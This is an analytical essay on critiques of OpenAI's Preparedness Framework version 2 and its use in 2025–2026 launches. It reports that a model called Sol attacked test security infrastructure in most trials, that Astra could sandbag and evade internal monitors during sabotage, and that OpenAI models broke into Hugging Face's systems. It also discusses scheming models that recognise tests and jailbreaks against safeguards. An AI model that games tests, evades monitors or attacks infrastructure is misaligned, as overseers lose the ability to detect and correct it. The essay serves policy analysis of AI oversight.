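Stein-Perlman worried that OpenAI would judge value alignment and instruction alignment by inferring a model's aims from its behaviour. He argued that behavioural testing "can't really produce strong evidence that models aren't scheming", because a model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none occurred during testing. He thought the record of past models was no better as proof.

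Suppose each action a model takes has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being catastrophic, and its developer tests 10,000 actions. The developer has about a 90% chance (0.99999^10,000) of seeing no catastrophic actions. If customers then use the model for 10 million actions, the expected number of catastrophic ones is 100.

More testing would help with this kind of failure. About 300,000 test actions would give the developer a 95% chance of seeing at least one bad one. But a scheming model need not fail at random, and if it could recognise tests and behave well in all of them, no number of tests would reveal its aims. An older model may also have a good record because it lacked the ability to behave badly.

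Behavioural tests can still reveal a bad model. In one test for Astra's launch, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, which is strong evidence of a problem. Astra never did, which is encouraging, but Stein-Perlman thought clean results like this could mislead.

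Other results from the same launch add to the doubt. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and could sometimes evade OpenAI's internal monitors while carrying out sabotage. It mostly did so when researchers told it to, and OpenAI found that overall Astra broke safety restrictions less often than Sol. The tests therefore show an ability to deceive the monitors rather than a wish to. That ability makes good behaviour less convincing as evidence and weakens the claim that oversight will catch a misaligned model.

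Stein-Perlman went somewhat too far if he meant that OpenAI had overlooked that a model might work against its safeguards. For system oversight, OpenAI proposes that testers train an "arbitrarily adversarial agent" and check whether the monitors catch it. This is close to the test he had asked for earlier, and it does not depend on the model's good intentions. OpenAI also made "Undermining Safeguards" a Research Category, and says it might respond to any such ability it discovers by requiring safeguards that hold up against it. But his narrower point stands, because the misalignment section does not include this response, and OpenAI could rely on value alignment alone.

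### Security controls and the people who decide

A model that reaches High in any Tracked Category requires security controls, which OpenAI sets out in an appendix. They include multi-factor authentication, limiting access to what each job needs, and "zero trust", which means verifying every user and device even inside the company's network. Stein-Perlman thought these principles were fine but that nobody could judge OpenAI's security from them. Two companies could follow them all and still differ greatly in how hard their models are to steal.

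He wanted OpenAI to say which attackers it intends to withstand and which it does not, as Anthropic had done. He also asked for stronger rules, such as making it very hard even for staff to download a model's weights. His most ambitious request was a plan for being able to reach SL5. This is the highest level on a security scale from the research organisation RAND and is designed to withstand attacks by the most capable states.

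Above all, Stein-Perlman wanted more accountability. OpenAI promises regular outside security audits, but it will share the findings internally and publish only summaries. He would have preferred transparent external audits, or at least statements that competent testers had tried a particular attack and failed. He also wanted OpenAI to report security incidents, which it had declined to do in the past. For example, the public learned only later that someone had stolen internal messages in early 2023. A company has good reason to keep the details of its defences private, but it could publish many of these results without helping attackers much.

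Stein-Perlman expected even less from the framework's internal checks. He advised readers to think of OpenAI as "doing whatever leadership wants", and did not expect the Safety Advisory Group, the board or its Safety and Security Committee to object successfully.

The decision rules in version 2 support part of this prediction. As in the first version, the chief executive, Sam Altman, has the final say and can act without the advisory group, so the group cannot block a launch. The leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, so members who displease it can lose their seats within a year. The board can still reverse a decision, and its committee can demand reports, but whether they would use these powers depends on their members. Mowshowitz was equally doubtful and called the arrangement "Sam Altman's call".

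OpenAI's later delays to Astra show that the leadership will sometimes choose caution even when doing so has drawbacks. Stein-Perlman's prediction was about what would happen if the leadership wanted to go ahead and someone else objected, so the delays do not contradict it.

### Persuasion and unknown unknowns

Version 2 removed persuasion as a risk category and the scorecard row for "unknown unknowns", and Stein-Perlman approved of both changes. Dropping persuasion "seems right to me", he wrote. OpenAI had focused on models changing people's views, which did not worry him much, though he remained somewhat worried about manipulation and deception. He was glad OpenAI removed the "unknown unknowns" row because he thought the company had ignored it.

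OpenAI said it dropped persuasion because the risks did not fit its criteria for severe harm. It argued that many of them need society-wide solutions, and said it would handle persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning and investigations of misuse. It gave no reason for dropping unknown unknowns.

Mowshowitz was "definitely not okay" with OpenAI's exclusion of persuasion. At the first version's Critical level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest. He argued that society could not deal with such a model even if it had prepared. He suspected OpenAI had excluded persuasion because the harm was neither immediate nor irreversible. But people under the influence of a very persuasive model might not want to stop it, so harm that looked reversible in theory might not be reversible in practice. He also thought an unknown-unknowns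 category was meant to prepare for dangers before anyone could name them.

The two critics were partly discussing different things. Stein-Perlman was judging the category as OpenAI had used it, mainly to test whether a model's articles and chatbots changed political opinions. Mowshowitz was thinking of a far more capable future model, though his argument overlaps with Stein-Perlman's remaining worry about manipulation. OpenAI could have removed a weak test without removing the category, and it could have made manipulation a Research Category, as it did with nuclear and radiological threats.

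OpenAI later restored part of the subject in a separate document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it wrote to comply with Californian and European rules. The framework lists "harmful manipulation" among its risks, but OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, sets no capability levels for this risk and still prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand.

### If a rival releases a dangerous model

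Version 2 also allows OpenAI to weaken its safeguards if another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable protection. The reasoning is that such a release would raise the risk to the world whatever OpenAI did, so OpenAI's safeguards would achieve less. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that weaker safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also acknowledge the change publicly, stay more protective than the other developer and share information to support that claim.

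Stein-Perlman called the clause good, although he did not trust OpenAI to remain more protective than its rival. He thought a public promise to do so was better than none, and that the clause might make it easier for OpenAI to admit that its safeguards were inadequate. Mowshowitz also gave it qualified approval. He wanted OpenAI to have to name the rival and wanted a trusted third party to compare the safeguards, since otherwise two companies could each claim the other was reckless.

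Neither discussed another passage that makes the clause less protective than it looks. OpenAI already lets the Safety Advisory Group consider the "baseline risk" from other companies' models when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient for any deployment. OpenAI has to make a public acknowledgement only when it formally adjusts the level of safeguards it requires. It has not published a definition of that level, so it could accept weaker safeguards because of a rival's model and treat the decision as an ordinary judgement that the risk was low enough.

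## Version 2 applied to launches, 2025 to 2026

### o3 and o4-mini

OpenAI launched o3 and o4-mini, the first models it assessed under version 2, on 16 April 2025, the day after it published the new rules. In the models' system card, OpenAI (2025) reported that the Safety Advisory Group had found that neither reached High in any of the three Tracked Categories. OpenAI therefore did not have to produce a Safeguards Report, though it added some safeguards anyway. It expected its models to reach High in biology soon, and wrote that they were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats.

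Stein-Perlman doubted that OpenAI could tell whether o3 had crossed the capability threshold. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, published on AI Lab Watch in June 2025, he argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results without explaining why the results showed their models to be safe. He wrote that of the four biology tests OpenAI reported, o3 did well on the first and matched or substantially outperformed human experts on the other three. He thought these results suggested that o3 had dangerous capabilities, and certainly didn't rule them out.

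The scores in the system card support him only partly, because OpenAI used more than one human standard:

| Biology test | Human scores | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long written answers on the five stages of making a biological threat | None | Above 20% at every stage with refusals removed; OpenAI said the test was "reaching saturation" |
| 350 virology troubleshooting questions, multiple choice | Average 40% | Above the average |
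| 108 open-ended questions on fixing faulty lab protocols | 19 PhD scientists: median 42%, consensus 54% | Above the median only with browsing on and refusals removed; always below the consensus |
| Multiple-choice questions on hands-on and obscure knowledge | PhD experts: 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% | Above 63%, below 80% |

Only one version of o3 beat the median scientist on lab protocols. That version deserves the most weight because, under version 2 of the framework, OpenAI should test with the strongest settings and a model that almost never refuses. This version of o3 did better than a typical individual on all three tests with a human comparison, but worse than the experts' consensus on two of them.

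Neither comparison settles whether o3 was High, because the threshold concerns what a novice could do with the model's help, and OpenAI did not explain how a test score translates into such help. A model might know more than most experts and still fail to get a beginner through months of laboratory work, or it might score below the experts and still help a beginner a great deal. So Stein-Perlman somewhat overstated the results, but he was right in his main objection that OpenAI did not say what result would have changed its conclusion.

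He made the same objection about cybersecurity. OpenAI said it rated o3 below High there because the model had not done well enough on professional-level hacking challenges and could not complete an attack on a simulated network unless OpenAI supplied part of the solution. o3 solved 59% of the professional challenges when given twelve attempts at each. Stein-Perlman said that Deep Research, an earlier OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes reports, had solved 70% without internet access. He complained that OpenAI had not said what score would indicate danger.

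In OpenAI's *Deep research system card*, however, the launched model scored 70% with browsing on and 47% with it off. Stein-Perlman may have meant a version without mitigations, whose settings OpenAI had adjusted for the test without browsing. Browsing matters because the model sometimes found published solutions online. When OpenAI counted single attempts and excluded those cases, the browsing model's professional score fell from 29.6% to 17.7%. OpenAI wrote that the 70% result fell short of its threshold for High, but readers can't tell by how much.

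The simulated network is better evidence that o3 was below High. OpenAI simulated a small online retailer's network, gave the model control of one computer and told it to steal sensitive data from the retailer's cloud storage. The attack required only known techniques, but the model had to find the weak points and put the steps in the right order. Neither o3 nor o4-mini succeeded, either unaided or when given a rough plan. Pattern Labs, an outside security company, found that o3 solved 16 of 19 easy challenges, 7 of 13 medium ones and none of the 4 hard ones. It concluded that o3 would give only limited help to a moderately skilled attacker. OpenAI's rating is therefore more convincing for cybersecurity than for biology, even without a published cut-off.

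Stein-Perlman also thought companies were underestimating their models by testing them badly. OpenAI gave its models only one attempt at AI research tasks, although in real use people can often try several times and keep the best result. He pointed out that when Google DeepMind recalculated a score on its AI research test to allow several attempts, the score rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72. He acknowledged that he had cherry-picked his examples, because companies published too little for a systematic comparison.

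Stein-Perlman first asked companies to report their results, explain how they interpreted them and say what would change their minds, which he thought "should be easy". He also wanted better elicitation and "some hard accountability", but accepted that these would take more effort.

### ChatGPT Agent and the first High rating

In July 2025 OpenAI treated a model, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology for the first time. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), the model could do multi-step research, operate a web browser, run code and connect to a user's other applications. Fortune (2025) reported that Keren Gu, a safety researcher at OpenAI, said the company had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully guide a novice to severe biological harm but had activated the safeguards anyway. OpenAI took the same precaution with its next main model, GPT-5.

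Stein-Perlman agreed that ChatGPT Agent might be dangerous in this way. But he noted in AI Lab Watch's *ChatGPT Agent* that the model performed about as well as o3 on OpenAI's dangerous-capability tests, and OpenAI had rated o3 below High only three months earlier. He thought OpenAI had never ruled out the danger for o3 either. o3 had outperformed 94% of experts on virology questions in the experts' own specialties.

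Similar scores had led to different ratings. Version 2 permits this because the Safety Advisory Group makes a "holistic judgment" and may consider evidence other than scores. The agent's extra tools could have justified more caution, or OpenAI may have become more careful. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right without a stated rule for interpreting the scores.

Before the new rating, OpenAI had argued that its models were safe because they lacked dangerous capabilities. After it, OpenAI could no longer rely on that argument if its safeguards failed, so it had to show that the safeguards, which Stein-Perlman called "load-bearing", worked.

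OpenAI trained ChatGPT Agent not to answer dangerous questions, used a separate monitor to block answers that got through, and planned to fix weaknesses quickly and ban offenders. The training prevented bad outputs for 88% of inputs in one test and 97% in another, and the monitor scored 84% on a third set. If the two layers failed independently, about 2% of dangerous requests would get past both, using the lower training score (12% of 16%). But a prompt that gets past the training may also be more likely to get past the monitor, and an attacker can keep trying.

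Stein-Perlman considered the safeguards moderately robust. He thought the weakest assumption was that users could not find a jailbreak that kept working, and he expected banned users to open new accounts. Outside testers, including the UK AI Security Institute, had found weaknesses, which OpenAI then fixed. That left him unable to tell how hard it would be to find more. He rated OpenAI's work on this launch about as good as Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's, and better than every other AI company's.

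A month later, *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) compared four companies that had made the same change. Stein-Perlman credited OpenAI, and especially Anthropic, with a reasonable plan against misuse and decent evidence that it worked, though not a complete argument for safety. He was less satisfied with security, where OpenAI said it had sufficiently minimised the risk but did not say which attackers it could keep out. He guessed that its protection was slightly above SL2, the second of the five levels on RAND's security scale. He thought current models needed SL3, because criminals might steal and publish the weights.

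Stein-Perlman did not ask OpenAI to go straight to SL5 security on its own, because he thought this would slow the company down and less careful rivals would overtake it. But he thought theft would become far more serious once models could greatly speed up AI research. If a rival could immediately steal such a model, the developer would have little lead left to use for safety work.

He still considered misuse through a company's own servers a relatively small problem, and examined it mainly to see how companies might handle harder ones. If they were already vague about keeping out criminals, he saw little reason to trust them to deal with misaligned models and theft by states.

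### When does version 2 require misalignment safeguards?

The ChatGPT Agent launch also brought back Stein-Perlman's question from April about when a model at High in cybersecurity needs misalignment safeguards.

The doubt comes from two tables in version 2. For a model at High in cybersecurity, OpenAI requires "safeguards meeting High standard against misalignment" if it will use the model internally on a large scale. The requirement has no condition about autonomy, but the neighbouring description of the risk is about models that could get past OpenAI's monitoring in "conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability". In the other table, OpenAI gives a "potential response" to Long-range Autonomy, which is to "require a 'misalignment' safeguards report" if the model is also High or Critical in any Tracked Category.

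The requirement can be read literally, so that a High rating in cybersecurity is enough to require the safeguards, or in light of the risk it is meant to address, so that a model that can't act alone for long doesn't need them. The second table complicates both readings because it suggests that a sufficiently autonomous model might need a misalignment report even if its only High rating was in biology.

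In the footnotes to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman wrote that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggered the safeguards, but perhaps only together with Long-range Autonomy. He also doubted that OpenAI would measure autonomy. In July he found no sign that it had done so for ChatGPT Agent, even though autonomy seemed central to OpenAI's plan. METR, an outside group, had tried to measure something similar for o3, and estimated that it had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take about an hour and a half. But version 2 does not specify how long a model must be able to work alone to count as having Long-range Autonomy.

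### The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute

The ambiguity had consequences in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and its first launch at the High capability level in cybersecurity. California's SB 53, which had taken effect in January, requires large AI companies to publish and follow safety frameworks and forbids misleading statements about their compliance. A breach of the Preparedness Framework could now lead to penalties.

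*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the misalignment safeguards. OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had meant to require the safeguards only for models that also had long-range autonomy. According to OpenAI, "proxy evaluations" had shown no such autonomy in the model, and its experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI acknowledged that it had no definitive test.

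The Midas Project answered that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also argued that if the rule was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before the launch. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

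Stein-Perlman's footnotes give OpenAI some support on this point, because they show that a critic with no wish to excuse the company had found the same passage unclear ten months earlier. But they also strengthen the Midas Project's complaint about timing, since the problem was visible long before any model reached High in cybersecurity. OpenAI instead explained its reading in the safety report released with the model.

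OpenAI's factual case depends on how well its proxy tests measure autonomy. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), OpenAI promoted the model's ability to take on "long-running tasks that involve research, tool use, and complex execution". Long-range Autonomy means carrying out something as serious as a cyberattack without human direction. The two differ, but they are close enough that readers would want to know how OpenAI distinguished them.

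The two readings might have led to the same safeguards. Lack of autonomous capability is one of the five claims OpenAI may use to show that it has dealt with misalignment, so even under the stricter reading, OpenAI could have argued that the model could not act alone. But it would have had to defend that claim as a safeguard, with tests showing that the model could not carry out the harm autonomously, whereas under OpenAI's own reading it only had to judge that the requirement did not apply.

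Nolan reported that penalties under SB 53 could reach millions of dollars. The California attorney general's office, which enforces the law, would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

### The Hugging Face break-in and the Critical threshold

In July 2026, after OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that the incident might mean OpenAI had already crossed its own red lines. The article also raised the question of misalignment safeguards again.

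Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute told KQED that if a foreign state had done the same thing, "We would likely call this a dangerous act of cyber-espionage". Chaudhry was judging how serious the break-in was. Version 2 defines Critical by what a model can do, and a serious attack doesn't necessarily require a Critical model.

The first route to Critical is exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help, so one break-in, however damaging, could not show that a model had reached Critical this way. The second route is carrying out a new kind of attack given only a broad goal. One break-in could be strong evidence of that, but only if the method was new, the target was well defended and nobody had guided the models through the steps.

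The incident is more relevant to the February dispute. If the models carried out the whole attack without human direction, OpenAI could hardly claim that they lacked long-range autonomy, as it had claimed about GPT-5.3-Codex. But that would not show that GPT-5.3-Codex had this ability five months earlier.

After further tests, OpenAI itself concluded on 1 September that Astra had abilities matching the first route to Critical. This shows that the experts were right to think OpenAI was near the Critical threshold, but it does not establish whether the models in the July incident had crossed it.

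### What OpenAI changed in 2026

By then OpenAI had announced that it was rewriting the framework. Version 2 remained in effect, since OpenAI applied its Critical threshold to Astra two weeks after the announcement. On 28 September OpenAI was still working on a framework for its new training safeguards. It had changed some of its practices before the new rules were in place. Constantin reported in August that OpenAI's new monitoring added about 20% in computing overhead, a substantial burden for a company short of time and chips.

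The reported closure of the Preparedness team is harder to assess because OpenAI disputes it. Constantin added the company's denial to her article a day after publishing it. Closing the team would not in itself breach version 2. The first version gave the team specific duties, including a monthly report, but version 2 assigns the formal duties to the Safety Advisory Group and OpenAI's leadership. The advisory group still needs somebody to run good tests, so a reorganisation could weaken its decisions without breaking a rule.

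OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes the company's protections at three stages. During research, OpenAI contains models in sandboxes, which are closed-off computing environments. During internal use, it tests their alignment and closely monitors their behaviour. After public release, it aims to protect against misuse and misalignment.

The measures for internal use largely meet a request Stein-Perlman made in 2025 for misalignment safeguards on models that OpenAI used internally to speed up its own research, even if they weren't High in cybersecurity. But he had also asked companies to keep explanations of their plans separate from binding commitments. A description of current practice is easier to change than a threshold in the framework, and harder for a regulator to enforce.

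OpenAI also included incident disclosure among its practices, which at least in principle meets his request for incident reporting. Sandboxes help contain a model, but they don't address his requests that OpenAI explain which thieves it can keep out and how it would reach SL5.
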